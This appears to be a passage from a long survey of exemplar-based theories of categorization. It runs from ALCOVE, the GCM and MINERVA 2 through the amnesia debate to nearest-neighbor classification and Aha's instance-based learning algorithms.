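The GCM does not explain where the attention weights come from, and researchers usually estimate them from people's answers. Kruschke's *ALCOVE* turned the model into a network that learns the weights from its mistakes. Each stored item has a unit whose activity is the item's similarity to the one being shown. Each unit has an adjustable connection to each category. To get the output for a category, the network multiplies each unit's activity by the strength of its connection to that category and adds the results.

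After each answer, the network calculates the error for each category by subtracting its output from the target, which is +1 for the right category and −1 for the wrong one. Each connection then changes by the error times the unit's activity times a learning rate. Suppose all connections start at 0, the item is a member of A, and the learning rate is 0.1. The error for A is 1, so the connection to A from the item's own unit, which has an activity of 1, rises by 0.1. The connection to A from a unit with an activity of 0.135 rises by 0.0135. The changes get smaller as the outputs approach their targets.

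The network uses the same error to adjust attention. If a stored item pushes the output in the wrong direction, the network increases attention to the dimensions on which that item differs from the current one, which makes the two less similar. If a stored item pushes the output in the right direction, the network decreases attention to those dimensions. In the four-item example, (0,1) gets useful support from (0,0), which differs on the second dimension, and misleading support from (1,1), which differs on the first, so attention shifts to the first dimension. With only (0,0) and (1,1) in memory, the items differ equally on both dimensions, so the errors don't favor either dimension.

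Nosofsky, Kruschke and McKinley (1992), in *Combining Exemplar-Based Category Representations and Connectionist Learning Rules*, tested whether learning from error matters for people. In the original context model, memory for an item grows by the same amount each time the item appears, however well the learner already knows it. This kind of learning couldn't explain an earlier result from Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower. In their experiment, 25 percent of cases belonged to category A and the rest to category B. One feature occurred in 60 percent of A cases and 20 percent of B cases, so 15 percent of all cases were A cases with the feature and another 15 percent were B cases with it. Given only that the feature is present, each category therefore has a probability of 50 percent, but people judged A substantially more likely than that.

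The context model predicts at most 50 percent, and 39 percent if a mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2. In Gluck and Bower's network, features compete to reduce the same error, and a feature that predicts the common category poorly ends up with a stronger connection to the rare one. But that network stores only connections from single features, not exemplars. Nosofsky and colleagues ran one experiment like Gluck and Bower's and another that extended Medin and Schaffer's. Only the network that combined stored exemplars with learning from error reproduced all the main effects in both.

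### Separate weights for each exemplar

With a single set of weights, a dimension matters equally for every item. Aha and Goldstone (1992), in *Concept Learning and Flexible Weighting*, showed that people can learn categories in which a dimension's importance varies between items. They used squares of eight sizes, each containing a vertical line in one of eight positions. Forty students each took part in one of two experiments and learned to classify twelve of the 64 combinations. In the first experiment, half of the training items were large squares, and those with the line slightly farther to the right belonged to category A. The other half were small squares, and the slightly larger ones belonged to category A.

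After four errorless passes through the training items, the students classified all 64 combinations. They generalized by size among the small squares and by line position among the large ones. One new item was equally close to the studied members of A and B, and 90 percent of the students put it in B, the category predicted by its size. The second experiment used training items from elsewhere in the space, to check that people hadn't just found certain sizes or positions unusually easy to tell apart. The students again used different dimensions in different regions.

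To explain this, Aha and Goldstone gave each stored item its own attention weights. When a new item's value on a dimension is close to the stored item's, their model relies mostly on the stored item's own weight for that dimension. As the values move apart, it relies more on a weight shared across the category. Its predictions correlated with the students' answers at 0.81 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with 0.66 in both for a simpler model with one set of weights for all items. On the eight new items chosen to separate the models, the flexible model matched the majority of students every time, and the simpler model matched it twice. The flexible model had six adjustable settings and the simpler one had four, but no values of those four would let the simpler model stretch one region of the space without changing the rest.

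The students' descriptions sound more like rules. In the first experiment, 15 of 20 said in effect that they checked whether the square was large, then looked at the line if it was and examined the size more carefully if it wasn't. The model reproduces their answers without containing any such instructions. A model that stored the two instructions might also reproduce them, and it would fit better with what the students said.

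### Rules and prototypes without a second system

By the late 1990s, several research groups had proposed that people have two systems for categorizing, one that stores examples and another that forms rules or prototypes. Robert Nosofsky and Mark Johansen replied in 2000 that an exemplar model with adjustable attention and sensitivity could produce most of the results used to support these proposals.

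One such result came from Gregory Ashby and his colleagues. Their participants classified items that varied on two dimensions, and the best possible dividing line between the categories had a slope of 0.6. All five participants used a flatter line, closer to the horizontal line that a simple verbal rule about the vertical dimension would give. Ashby's group took this as a sign that a verbal system was competing with an implicit one. Nosofsky and Johansen found that the GCM also produces a flatter line when its attention weights maximize accuracy, because the vertical dimension is more informative. The slope was 0.27 with one such set of weights and 0.56 with equal weights. These weights could improve accuracy very little, for example from 68.3 to 69.7 percent, so it was doubtful that people would notice the gain. But ALCOVE, which learns only from its errors, shifted its attention weights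 in the same direction.

Nosofsky and Johansen also modeled differences between people. Nosofsky, Thomas Palmeri and Stephen McKinley had earlier trained 227 people on Medin and Schaffer's five-four structure and recorded how each person classified the seven new items. The patterns varied widely, as they would if people had picked different one-feature rules and memorized the exceptions. A version of the GCM that gave everyone the same attention weights had failed to reproduce this variety. Nosofsky and Johansen divided the simulated learners into five groups. Four groups each put about 95 percent of their attention on a different feature, and the fifth spread its attention in the most useful way. The model then accounted for 88 percent of the variation in how often each pattern occurred. Exemplars can therefore explain the data, but the fit isn't evidence against rules, because someone who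 puts 95 percent of their attention on one feature is hard to distinguish from someone following a rule about that feature.

For a third case, Nosofsky and Johansen ran a new experiment. Michael Erickson and Kruschke had taught people a rule with two exceptions, then tested pairs of new items that were equally far from the rule's boundary but at different distances from an exception. People treated the nearer item as an exception 11 percent of the time and the farther one 10 percent of the time, which suggested that they were applying the rule to both. The display had shown each item's value on each dimension as a number. Nosofsky and Johansen repeated the experiment without the numbers, and among the 96 people who learned the categories, the figures became 34 and 4 percent. The GCM, with three adjustable settings, accounted for 97.3 percent of the variation in the new answers, compared with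 98.5 percent for Erickson and Kruschke's combined model, which had eight. Nosofsky and Johansen concluded that people in the original experiment had stored the numbers as part of the items. The numbers may also have made the rule easier to state and follow, in which case people do use rules when the display makes it convenient.

Low sensitivity (c) is the main explanation for prototype-like results. In Smith and Minda's sets of fourteen words, each category had an exception that closely resembled the other category's prototype. If learners discriminate poorly at first, c is low and each mismatch reduces similarity only a little. Suppose a mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.7 and γ is 3. The GCM then classifies the prototypes correctly 96 percent of the time but the exceptions only 23 percent of the time, because an exception's many near neighbors in the wrong category outweigh its own stored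 copy. If practice lowers the multiplier to 0.2, the GCM classifies the exceptions correctly 94 percent of the time, so its behavior shifts from prototype-like to exemplar-like even though it stores the same words.

Nosofsky and Johansen claimed only that their account was sufficient, not that it was better than the alternatives, and they admitted choosing some of the settings after seeing the results. But the GCM can't fit everything. In an earlier study, Nosofsky and his colleagues told people to use particular rules, and the model failed badly, while rule models fit the results well.

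### Kernel logistic regression and overfitting

In 2008, Frank Jäkel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Felix Wichmann, who came to these models from machine learning, showed that ALCOVE computes its answers in the same way as kernel logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and that the GCM's computation is closely related. A kernel is a function that measures how alike two items are, as the GCM's similarity function does. Logistic regression turns a score z into a probability by the formula 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)), so a score of 0 gives 0.5. In the kernel version, z is a weighted sum of the new item's similarities to the training items.

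If ALCOVE's outputs for the two categories are f_A and f_B, it answers A with probability exp(f_A) ÷ (exp(f_A) + exp(f_B)). Dividing the top and bottom by exp(f_A) gives:

P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(f_A − f_B)))

Both outputs are weighted sums of similarities to the same stored items, so their difference is one too, and the formula is kernel logistic regression. For the GCM, dividing the top and bottom of S_A ÷ (S_A + S_B) by S_A gives:

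P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(ln S_A − ln S_B)))

The form is the same, but the GCM takes the logarithm of each sum before subtracting. This makes a large difference for items unlike anything in memory, even when both models have the same memories and similarity function. If the total similarities are 0.001 for A and 0.0001 for B, the GCM uses only their ratio and answers A with probability 0.91. ALCOVE, with all its connections to the right categories set to 1, uses their difference and is almost exactly at chance.

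The comparison also exposed a weakness in ALCOVE, which can learn any assignment of items to categories, even a random one, because each stored item has its own connections. If two items have a similarity of 0.99 and targets of +1 and −1, weights of 100 and −100 produce the right outputs (100 − 99 = 1 and 99 − 100 = −1). But these weights also make the network's outputs for other items depend on tiny differences in their similarity to these two. This is overfitting, in which a learner fits the peculiarities of its training items and does worse on new ones. A high c can have a similar effect, because each new item then gets the category of its nearest neighbor in memory.

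The usual remedy is regularization, which penalizes large weights during learning. If the learner minimizes its squared errors plus 0.01 times the sum of the squared weights, the best weights for the two items fall from 100 and −100 to about 0.99 and −0.99. The outputs are then only 0.01 and −0.01, so the learner no longer gives nearly identical items very different outputs. Jäkel and his coauthors noted that ALCOVE gets a similar benefit from a low learning rate if every training item is new, because no single item can change the connections much. If the same few items repeat, as in many category experiments, the network can keep adjusting until it fits them perfectly.

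They concluded that a model which stores only examples can generalize, contrary to what critics had claimed, since kernel methods did so very well on practical problems. They also thought exemplar theorists had relied too heavily on similarity as the whole explanation. How well such a model handles new items depends on its similarity function and on whatever limits the weights, and both have to suit the categories it is learning.

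### Are the weights a hidden abstraction?

Attention weights can seem to be the kind of knowledge that exemplar theories claim to do without, because they describe whole categories rather than individual members. For example, they may encode that the first dimension matters and the second does not. By the definition of abstraction used here, a learned set of attention weights is an abstraction, even if everything else in memory is an individual item.

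The two-item example supports this objection. Whether the model puts (0,1) in A or B depends entirely on the weights, and the two stored items don't determine the weights, which have to come from somewhere else, such as earlier tasks or instructions. In the four-item example, a learner could work out from memory that the second dimension never affects the category, so the weights contain no information that the items don't. But the weights still summarize a pattern across all the items, and the model uses that summary whenever it classifies something new.

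Some of Nosofsky and Johansen's explanations require more knowledge of this kind. In a study by Lance Rips, people judged a round object three inches across to be more similar to a quarter but more likely to be a pizza, apparently because pizzas vary in size and quarters don't. Nosofsky and Johansen proposed that people use a higher sensitivity for quarters than for pizzas. That would explain the choice, but a separate sensitivity for each category encodes how much the category varies.

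Attention can also explain a result without favoring exemplar models over prototype models. When each category has one stored member, that member is also the category's average, so a prototype model with the same attention weights would produce the same table. Nosofsky and Johansen acknowledged that a prototype model with well-chosen weights would also flatten the dividing line in Ashby's experiment.

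The weights determine only which dimension counts, while the stored items determine which value goes with which category. If the two stored items trade categories, P(A) for (0,1) drops from 0.96 to 0.04 under the same weights. A prototype model also cannot reproduce the advantage of 1010 over 1110 in the five-four structure under any set of weights, whereas the GCM can derive it from the stored items.

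## MINERVA 2: a summary computed at the moment of recall

The generalized context model can choose between categories, but it can't describe a typical member of one. People can, which suggests that they may store a summary. Hintzman designed MINERVA 2 to test whether people could instead build the summary from memories of single experiences when they need it. Posner and Keele had already written that abstraction might happen only at the test. Richard Semon had proposed a similar theory in 1909, comparing recall to a choir in which the shared tune drowns out any single odd voice.

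### Traces, cues and echoes

In MINERVA 2, an experience is a list of features, each with the value +1, −1 or 0, where 0 means that the feature is missing or unknown. Every experience leaves its own trace, so someone who meets the same dog five times has five traces of it. To retrieve something, the model compares a cue with all the traces at once:

S = (sum of cue feature × trace feature) ÷ N

N is the number of features that are nonzero in the cue, the trace or both. A match adds 1 to the sum and a mismatch subtracts 1, so similarity runs from −1 to 1. The activation of a trace is the cube of its similarity, A = S³.

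Hintzman calls memory's response to a cue the echo. Its intensity is the total activation of the traces, which serves as a signal of familiarity. Its content is a pattern. The model computes this pattern by multiplying the features of each trace by that trace's activation and adding the results across traces. The echo can fill in features that the cue leaves blank, so a name can retrieve a face, or the reverse.

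Cubing keeps weak matches from outweighing strong ones. Without it, four traces with a similarity of 0.2 to the cue would count as much as one trace with a similarity of 0.8. Cubing changes these values to 0.008 and 0.512, so it would take 64 of the weaker traces to equal the stronger one.

### Four traces and two cues

Suppose memory holds four traces, each the pattern (+,+,+,+) with a different feature flipped. The table shows how strongly two cues activate these traces. The first cue is (+,+,+,+) itself, which isn't stored, and the second is one of the four traces.

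| Stored trace | Activation by (+,+,+,+) | Activation by (−,+,+,+) |
|---|---|---|
| (−,+,+,+) | 0.125 | 1 |
| (+,−,+,+) | 0.125 | 0 |
| (+,+,−,+) | 0.125 | 0 |
| (+,+,+,−) | 0.125 | 0 |
| Intensity of the echo | 0.5 | 1 |

The unstored pattern matches each trace on three features and mismatches it on one, so its similarity to each trace is 0.5 and each trace's activation is 0.125. On every feature, three traces contribute +0.125 and one contributes −0.125, so the content of the echo is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which is the unstored pattern at a quarter of its original strength.

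The second cue matches its own trace perfectly. It agrees with each of the other three traces on two features and disagrees on two, so its similarity to them is 0, and the content of the echo is exactly the stored trace, (−1, 1, 1, 1). The same four traces and the same formula therefore produce an abstraction for the first cue and recall for the second.

Without the cube, the intensities would be 2 for the unstored pattern and 1 for the stored one, so the unstored pattern would count as twice as familiar. Some theorists had argued that combining experiences at retrieval has the same effect as combining them in storage. This holds for Knapp and Anderson's network, where activation is proportional to similarity, but not for MINERVA 2, because the cube requires a separate similarity for each trace, which a memory that had already merged its traces could not compute.

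### Why old items fade faster than the prototype

MINERVA 2 models forgetting by setting random features to 0. Suppose each of the four traces loses one feature at random. The cue (−,+,+,+) now has a similarity of 0.75 to its own trace, and the contributions of the other three traces cancel out on average, so the average intensity falls from 1 to 0.42. A trace that loses its flipped feature becomes more similar to the unstored pattern, at 0.75, while a trace that loses any other feature drops to 0.25. The unstored pattern's average intensity therefore falls only from 0.50 to 0.47, which makes it more familiar than the stored one.

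Hintzman tested this on a larger scale with traces of 23 features, ten for the name of a category and thirteen for a pattern. Three categories had three, six and nine members, and each member differed from its prototype in four of the thirteen features. The program classified old and new patterns by comparing the name in each echo with the three real names. It then lost 75 percent of its stored features and classified the patterns again. Across 300 simulated learners, accuracy fell less for the prototypes than for the stored patterns, as it does in people. A prototype moderately matches several traces, which can compensate for one another when features disappear, whereas a stored pattern depends on one excellent match.

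The program reproduced several other human results. It classified old patterns better than equally distorted new ones. Among new patterns, it did best on prototypes and worst on the most distorted ones, and it was more accurate for larger categories. It also put more random patterns into larger categories, 34 percent into the largest and 22 percent into the smallest. People make the same mistake, which is hard for prototype theories to explain. If a larger category gives people a better-defined prototype, they should be less likely to mistake a random pattern for a member.

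The simulation agrees with the human data only in the direction of the effects, because Hintzman did not try to match the human figures. Forgetting was faster in the simulation than in people, especially for new members of large categories. Storing six copies of each pattern instead of one slowed the forgetting and brought the curves closer to the human ones.

Posner and Keele's participants classified new patterns better after training on more varied ones, whereas MINERVA 2 does better after less varied training. But the participants had trained until they reached a set level of accuracy, and the group with varied patterns had needed more trials. When the program stored ten copies of each moderately distorted pattern, it outperformed a version with one copy of each mildly distorted pattern in nine of twelve comparisons, including all six with new distortions. Homa and Cultice had found in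 1984 that people also do better after less varied training if the number of trials is the same. So extra practice may explain some of the benefit of variety, which had seemed to show that people learn how much a category varies.

### Asking memory for a typical member

When Hintzman used a category's name as the cue, the echo contained a pattern that resembled the prototype. Its average correlation with the prototype was 0.62 for categories with three members and 0.79 for those with nine. In one example from a nine-member category, the echo was closer to the prototype than any stored pattern was. Only one of the echo's thirteen features had the wrong sign, while every stored pattern had four wrong.

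Retrieving a name from a pattern gave a noisier result, because the echo included features of the other categories' names. Hintzman therefore used the echo as a new cue and repeated the process. After three or four rounds, the echo was usually a nearly perfect copy of one stored name, though occasionally the wrong one.

The repeated cues also let the program reproduce a finding that Renée Elio and John Anderson had used against exemplar theories in 1981. People classify a new item better if the two studied items it resembles also resemble each other. The studied items' similarity to the new item doesn't predict this by itself, so Elio and Anderson inferred that people had stored a generalization. The program's first echo showed no reliable difference, with 71 percent correct for similar pairs and 68 percent for dissimilar ones. By the third echo, the figures were 72 and 57 percent. The gap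 grew because accuracy on dissimilar pairs fell, so the program doesn't show how similar pairs could help.

MINERVA 2 allows for stored summaries, because a person who reflects on an echo has a new experience, which leaves a trace like any other. Hintzman thought this would rarely happen in category experiments and that such a trace would do little to help classify particular items.

### Other theories built on instances

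Lee Brooks had argued in 1978, in *Nonanalytic Concept Formation and Memory for Instances*, that people often classify a new thing by its overall resemblance to one they remember, without working out which features matter. His participants memorized letter strings paired with the names of cities and animals. They didn't know that the strings paired with Old World names followed one set of rules and the strings paired with New World names followed another. After Brooks pointed out the distinction, they sorted new strings better than chance, although they hadn't been looking for categories while they learned.

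Gordon Logan applied the idea to skill in 1988. In his instance theory of automaticity, a beginner works out each answer by some general method, and every attempt leaves a trace. On later attempts, the method races against all the traces, and the fastest one determines the response. The more traces there are, the faster the quickest is likely to be, so practice brings large gains at first and smaller ones later. In one of Logan's tasks, people checked sums such as A + 2 = C. Beginners count through the alphabet, but after enough practice they remember the answer. The original theory required a trace of the same problem, so it mainly explains recall. Thomas Palmeri later extended the race to include similar traces, so that practice on one item can speed up responses to others.

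Word meaning is a harder case because a dictionary-like summary of each word seems natural. But how typical a member of a category seems depends on context. Roth and Shoben (1983) found that people normally rank coffee as the most typical beverage, then tea, then milk. After reading about a truck driver having a donut at a truck stop, they put milk ahead of tea. A single stored prototype of "beverage" gives only one order. Hintzman added four context features to each trace and got a similar reversal. In one context, the program correctly classified patterns resembling the "tea" item 90 percent of the time and those resembling the "milk" item 45 percent of the time. In the other context, the figures were 68 percent for "tea" and 88 percent for "milk".

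In 2018, Randall Jamieson and colleagues extended this approach to large bodies of text in *An Instance Theory of Semantic Memory*. Many language models of the time learned one list of numbers per word, which blends the word's senses and favors the common ones. Jamieson's model instead stores a trace of each passage and computes a word's meaning from the echo when the word is the cue. If the cue is "bank" and "river", traces of passages about rivers dominate the echo, and traces about money contribute little. Because the traces are stored separately, the model can still recover a word's rare senses.

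### The challenge from amnesia

If people use the same traces to classify things and to recognize them, damage to the traces should impair both abilities. In 1993, Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire tested people with amnesia, who have great difficulty remembering new events, and people with normal memory. Participants saw 40 distortions of one dot pattern without being told that these formed a category. They were then told about the category and judged whether new patterns belonged to it. The patients were right 59.9 percent of the time, not reliably worse than the comparison group. In the recognition task, participants saw five unrelated patterns eight times each, then tried to tell them from five new ones. People with normal memory were right about 80 percent of the time, and the patients did significantly worse.

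Knowlton and Squire concluded that there are two memory systems, one for particular items and one for categories, and that amnesia spares the second. A patient known as E.P., a more extreme case from two years later, classified 61.1 percent of the patterns correctly but recognized old ones no better than chance.

Exemplar theorists begin their reply by distinguishing recognition from classification. In *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, Nosofsky proposed that recognition depends on an item's total similarity to everything in memory, while classification depends on how that similarity is divided between categories. MINERVA 2 similarly uses intensity for recognition and content for classification. Nosofsky applied the proposal to an experiment in which people learned descriptions of the members of two clubs. They were most confident about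 which club the unseen prototypes belonged to, but they gave higher recognition ratings to descriptions they had seen often. An exemplar model with one adjustable number predicted both results. It assigned the prototypes to the right club with probability 0.87, compared with 0.78 for the frequent descriptions, but the prototypes' total similarity was only 5.5, compared with 14.9 for the frequent descriptions.

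Nosofsky and Zaki (1998), in *Dissociations Between Categorization and Recognition in Amnesic and Normal Individuals*, explained the results from amnesia with the same model and a single memory. They assumed patients have lower sensitivity, c, which makes different traces harder to tell apart. A simplified example shows why this affects recognition more. Suppose new category members are at distance 1 from all 40 studied patterns and random patterns are at distance 2. Members then have 7.4 times the total similarity of random patterns if c is 2, and 2.7 times if c is 1. In the recognition task, suppose all the patterns are at distance 2 from each other. An old pattern then has 11.7 times the total similarity of a new one if c is 2, but only 2.3 times if c is 1. Lowering c changes recognition from the easier task to the harder one because recognition depends on one exact match, while classification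 depends on many moderate ones.

Nosofsky and Zaki also tested people with normal memory after different delays, and the results closely matched those of the patients and their controls. Students tested after a week classified 57 percent of the patterns correctly. Jamieson and two other colleagues produced a similar effect in 2010 by limiting study time. According to Curtis's *Reinterpreting selective impairments in memory* (2017), people studied letter strings for either six seconds or a tenth of a second each. The two groups were equally good at judging whether new strings followed the same rules, but the group with less study time was worse at recognizing old strings. MINERVA 2 predicts this kind of difference if brief study leaves incomplete traces.

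The single-memory account implies that amnesia should slightly impair classification too. In 2004, Safa Zaki pooled the results of earlier studies and found a small but reliable deficit that the individual studies had been too small to detect. However, some of those studies used tasks that differ considerably from Knowlton and Squire's.

### Classifying patterns without any training

E.P.'s results are harder to explain with a weaker version of normal memory, since he showed no recognition at all. Palmeri and Flanery (1999), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Perceptual Categorization and Recognition Memory*, suspected that the classification test didn't require any memory of the training. They describe an experiment in which they told students that dot patterns had flashed on a screen too quickly to notice, when in fact there had been no patterns. The students' recognition was at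 chance, but they classified 60.4 percent of the test patterns correctly, about as many as E.P. and the other patients. They could identify the category from the test alone, because its members resembled one another and the random patterns did not.

This result weakens the evidence for both a separate category memory and exemplar models. A model that attributes the patients' scores to their traces of the training patterns fits the scores of people without such traces equally well. Palmeri and Flanery suggested a better test, in which the nonmembers are distortions of a second prototype. People could then notice two groups of patterns but would need to remember the training to know which group belonged to the category.

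Learning during the test also complicates an argument for prototypes that Smith and Minda had already made about their nonsense words. In *Journey to the Center of the Category*, they extended the argument to the dot patterns. People accept prototypes much more readily than distant members, and the difference is larger than exemplar models predict. Zaki and Nosofsky replied in 2007 that much of this difference may come from what people learn from the test patterns.

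Some evidence suggests that patients do learn from the training. Bozoki, Grossman and Smith (2006) tested people with mild Alzheimer's disease on drawings of invented animals, with and without training. Trained patients distinguished members from nonmembers better than untrained patients did, and training helped them about as much as it helped healthy people. This shows that severe memory problems can leave category learning largely intact, although a little surviving memory for the animals could also have helped.

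Models with a single memory have not yet explained everything that amnesia spares. Curtis simulated several findings with a later version of MINERVA 2 that treats amnesia as poor storage. The model reproduced the difference between classification and recognition, and the finding that amnesia impairs recognition of studied words more than identification of those words when they flash briefly on a screen. But it did not reproduce the opposite pattern, in which identification is impaired but recognition is not. It also did not convincingly explain how patients complete the beginnings of words they have recently seen.

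## Instance-based learning and case-based reasoning in computer science

Anyone can list the examples stored in a computer program that uses them to classify new items, unlike the memory traces that a patient with amnesia still has, which nobody can inspect. Computer scientists and statisticians have designed such methods since the 1950s, mostly to get accurate answers rather than to model people. They proved how accurate the methods can become and measured what happens when a program discards most of its examples.

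### The nearest-neighbor rule

In *Discriminatory Analysis*, a report for the US Air Force School of Aviation Medicine, Fix and Hodges (1951) asked how to decide which of two sources an item came from, given only a sample from each. The usual methods, like prototype learners, assumed that each source had a simple form. Fix and Hodges wanted a method that worked without this assumption.

Their method finds the k stored items closest to the new one from the two samples combined. Suppose M of these come from sample A, which has m items, and N come from sample B, which has n. The simplest version assigns the new item to A if M/m is larger than N/n. When the samples are the same size, this is a majority vote among the neighbors.

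Fix and Hodges proved that as the samples grow, this method almost always gives the same answer as the best possible rule, which uses the true probabilities, provided that the probabilities vary continuously and k grows more slowly than the samples. For example, k might be 10 for samples of 100 and 100 for samples of 10,000. The vote then becomes more reliable while the neighbors get closer to the new item. The proof covers only the limit, so a second report under the same title, *Discriminatory Analysis* (Fix and Hodges, 1952), examined small samples.

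### Cover and Hart's bound

The simplest case is k = 1, where the program copies the category of the closest stored item. In *Nearest neighbor pattern classification*, Cover and Hart (1967) proved that with unlimited data, this rule makes at most twice as many errors as the best possible rule.

To see why, suppose that 90 percent of the items with certain features belong to category A and 10 percent to B. The best rule is to always answer A, which is wrong 10 percent of the time. No rule can do better, because the features don't determine the category. With unlimited data, the nearest stored item has practically the same features as the new one, so it too has a 90 percent chance of belonging to A. Copying its category is wrong when one of the two items is an A and the other a B, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 percent.

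In general, if the best rule is wrong with probability r at some point, copying the neighbor is wrong with probability 2r(1 − r). Averaging over all points gives the bound for two categories:

R ≤ 2R*(1 − R*)

R is the error rate of the nearest-neighbor rule and R* is the lowest possible error rate. The average can't exceed the right-hand side because the curve 2r(1 − r) bends downward. If the features determine the category, R* is 0, and the nearest-neighbor rule's error rate is also 0 in the limit.

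Using more neighbors closes the remaining gap. In the same example, a majority vote of three neighbors picks the less common category only 2.8 percent of the time, and the error rate falls from 18 to 12.2 percent. The error rate approaches 10 percent as k grows, in line with Fix and Hodges's result.

A program that copies the category of the most similar stored item has memorized everything, including accidents. In the example, it returns the stored category for every stored item, even the 10 percent that are Bs among As. If the features vary continuously, a new item almost never matches a stored one exactly, so every correct answer to a new item is generalization. The same program can therefore memorize completely and generalize well, without any averages or rules.

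The bound holds only if the stored items and the new ones come from the same source, so it doesn't cover extrapolation. Cover and Hart's proof also assumes that nearby items have nearly the same category probabilities. *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2014) describes their version of this condition, which applies to any space with a measure of distance. Roughly, the probabilities must change continuously around every point where items occur, except at single points where items occur repeatedly. Later proofs, including one by Charles Stone, removed this condition for items described by a fixed list of numbers. But the bound applies only as the number of examples grows without limit, and it doesn't show how many are enough.

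### Three programs that store different amounts

*Instance-Based Learning Algorithms* (Aha, Kibler and Albert, 1991) studies learning from limited data. Exemplar models from psychology, including Medin and Schaffer's, were among its inspirations. It compares three programs that differ in what they keep but use the same similarity function, based on straight-line distance after all features are put on the same scale.

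IB1 keeps every training item and gives each new item the category of the nearest one. Aha and colleagues proved that if a category has a boundary of limited length, IB1 will learn it approximately from a finite number of examples. Its mistakes fall in a narrow strip along the boundary, except for those on a small fraction of items that have no close neighbor in memory. A category can consist of several separate regions of any shape, but one with a longer boundary takes more examples to learn.

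If mistakes occur only near the boundary, items deep inside a category are mostly redundant. IB2 therefore classifies each training item as it arrives and keeps only those it misclassifies, most of which lie near a boundary. On the voting records of members of the US House of Representatives, IB2 kept 11.1 percent of the training items and identified a member's party 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 91.8 percent for IB1.

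IB2 performs poorly when the data contain errors, or noise. It usually misclassifies an item with a wrong value and therefore keeps it. Because IB2 keeps few other items, the bad one influences many later classifications. In one artificial task, Aha and colleagues replaced each feature value with a random one 10 percent of the time. IB2 kept 76 of 250 items, and 20 of the 76 were noisy.

IB3 also keeps the items it gets wrong, but it tests them before using them. It records how often each stored item would have given the right category for later training items near it, and compares this accuracy with how common the item's category is overall. IB3 starts using an item if its accuracy is clearly higher and deletes it if its accuracy is clearly lower. In a task of recognizing digits on a faulty display, one stored item was right 46 percent of the time, although its digit made up only 12 percent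 of the training items. IB3 accepted this item only after processing 120 items. On the noisy artificial task, IB3 ended up using 25 of the 250 items, none of them noisy.

The table shows the three programs' average accuracy on new items over 50 trials, with the percentage of training items used in brackets. IB1 always uses all of them. The last column gives results for C4, a program that learns a decision tree (a branching set of rules).

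| Task | IB1 | IB2 | IB3 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party from voting record | 91.8 | 90.9 (11.1) | 91.6 (7.4) | 95.5 |
| Location of primary tumor | 34.7 | 32.9 (71.3) | 38.6 (16.4) | 37.8 |
| Digits on a faulty display | 70.5 | 62.4 (41.5) | 71.7 (28.7) | 68.3 |
| Artificial waveforms | 75.2 | 69.6 (32.5) | 73.8 (14.6) | 70.7 |
| Heart disease, Cleveland | 75.7 | 71.4 (30.4) | 78.0 (7.7) | 75.5 |
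| Heart disease, Hungary | 58.7 | 55.9 (36.0) | 80.5 (7.5) | 78.2 |

IB3 was more accurate than IB1 on four of the six tasks. The largest difference was on the Hungarian heart patients, where IB3 discarded more than 90 percent of the cases and correctly diagnosed 80.5 percent of new patients, compared with 58.7 percent for IB1. So how much a program memorizes is a poor guide to how well it will generalize.

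IB3 also partly resembles a prototype theory. The items it accepts tend to lie well inside their categories, because those predict their neighbors best. But they are still real items, and a category can have many of them. Gary Bradshaw had tried a program that averages similar items instead of discarding them. Aha and colleagues thought this riskier because an average can fall outside its own category, as it does when the members form a ring and their average lies in the hole.

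IB3 has trouble telling a rare but genuine group from noise. Eleven of the 22 categories in the tumor data had fewer than ten cases each, too few to build up a good prediction record. Language raises the same problem because it has many small groups of exceptions. In later experiments on English pronunciation with a version of IB1, removing atypical items from memory seriously reduced accuracy on new words. It did little harm to remove items that predicted their neighbors badly, a test close to IB3's, or to store each distinct item once instead of every time it occurred.

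### Learning in advance and computing on demand

C4 does most of its computation during training, when it builds a decision tree. Classifying a new item then takes only a few quick checks. IB1 does little more than store items during training, and it works out how they apply to a new item when that item arrives. Computer scientists call the first approach eager learning and the second lazy learning. MINERVA 2 is also lazy, since it computes a summary only when given a cue.

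Waiting until a new item arrives to process stored examples reduces the work of learning but increases the work of answering. With 1,000 stored items and 20 features, a simple search makes 20,000 comparisons for every new item. Craig Stanfill and David Waltz accepted this extra computation when they proposed memory-based reasoning in 1986. Most AI researchers then assumed that expert knowledge consisted of rules, but Stanfill and Waltz treated finding the best match in memory as the main form of inference. Their program, MBRtalk, pronounced English words by comparing them with stored examples. It ran on the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors that could search many examples at once. Linguists later used memory-based programs to model inflection.

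Keeping the items also lets a program classify them again for a purpose nobody had in mind during training, an advantage Medin and Schaffer had pointed out. Aha and colleagues take an example from the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, the category of things sold at a garage sale.

With enough data, the two approaches may give similar answers. Aha and colleagues trained IB1 and C4 on the same randomly chosen points from a square, and the programs divided the square in similar ways. They suspected that simple rule learners, decision trees, instance-based programs and neural networks would all learn nearly the same categories, given enough examples. With fewer examples, the approaches can differ. C4 did better on the voting records because party membership closely followed individual votes, which suits a program that tests one feature at a time.

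### When the nearest item is the wrong one

Cover and Hart's bound holds for many measures of distance, but with limited data the choice of measure matters a great deal. Aha and colleagues give the example of learning which whole numbers are even when the only feature is the number itself. If memory holds every whole number up to 100 except 37, the nearest neighbors of 37 are 36 and 38, and both give the wrong answer. Storing more numbers doesn't help. If the feature is the last digit instead, a few examples are enough. Whoever chooses the features therefore does part of the generalizing before the program stores any examples.

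Irrelevant features cause a similar problem. Suppose items have twelve yes-or-no features and only the first determines the category. One stored item differs from the new item only on that feature, so it belongs to a different category. Another belongs to the same category as the new item but differs from it on two irrelevant features. A program that weights all features equally selects the stored item with fewer mismatches and so assigns the new item to the wrong category.

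In *Learning Relative Attribute Weights for Instance-Based Concept Descriptions*, Aha and McNulty used this task to test a version of the GCM that learns its attention weights. After each guess, the program compares the new item with its most similar neighbor in the category it guessed. The features that gain the most weight are those on which the two items agree if the guess was right, and those on which they differ if it was wrong. The program learned the category far faster than the same program with equal weights. When they gave it five overlapping categories, each depending on a different feature, it did better with a separate set of weights for each category.

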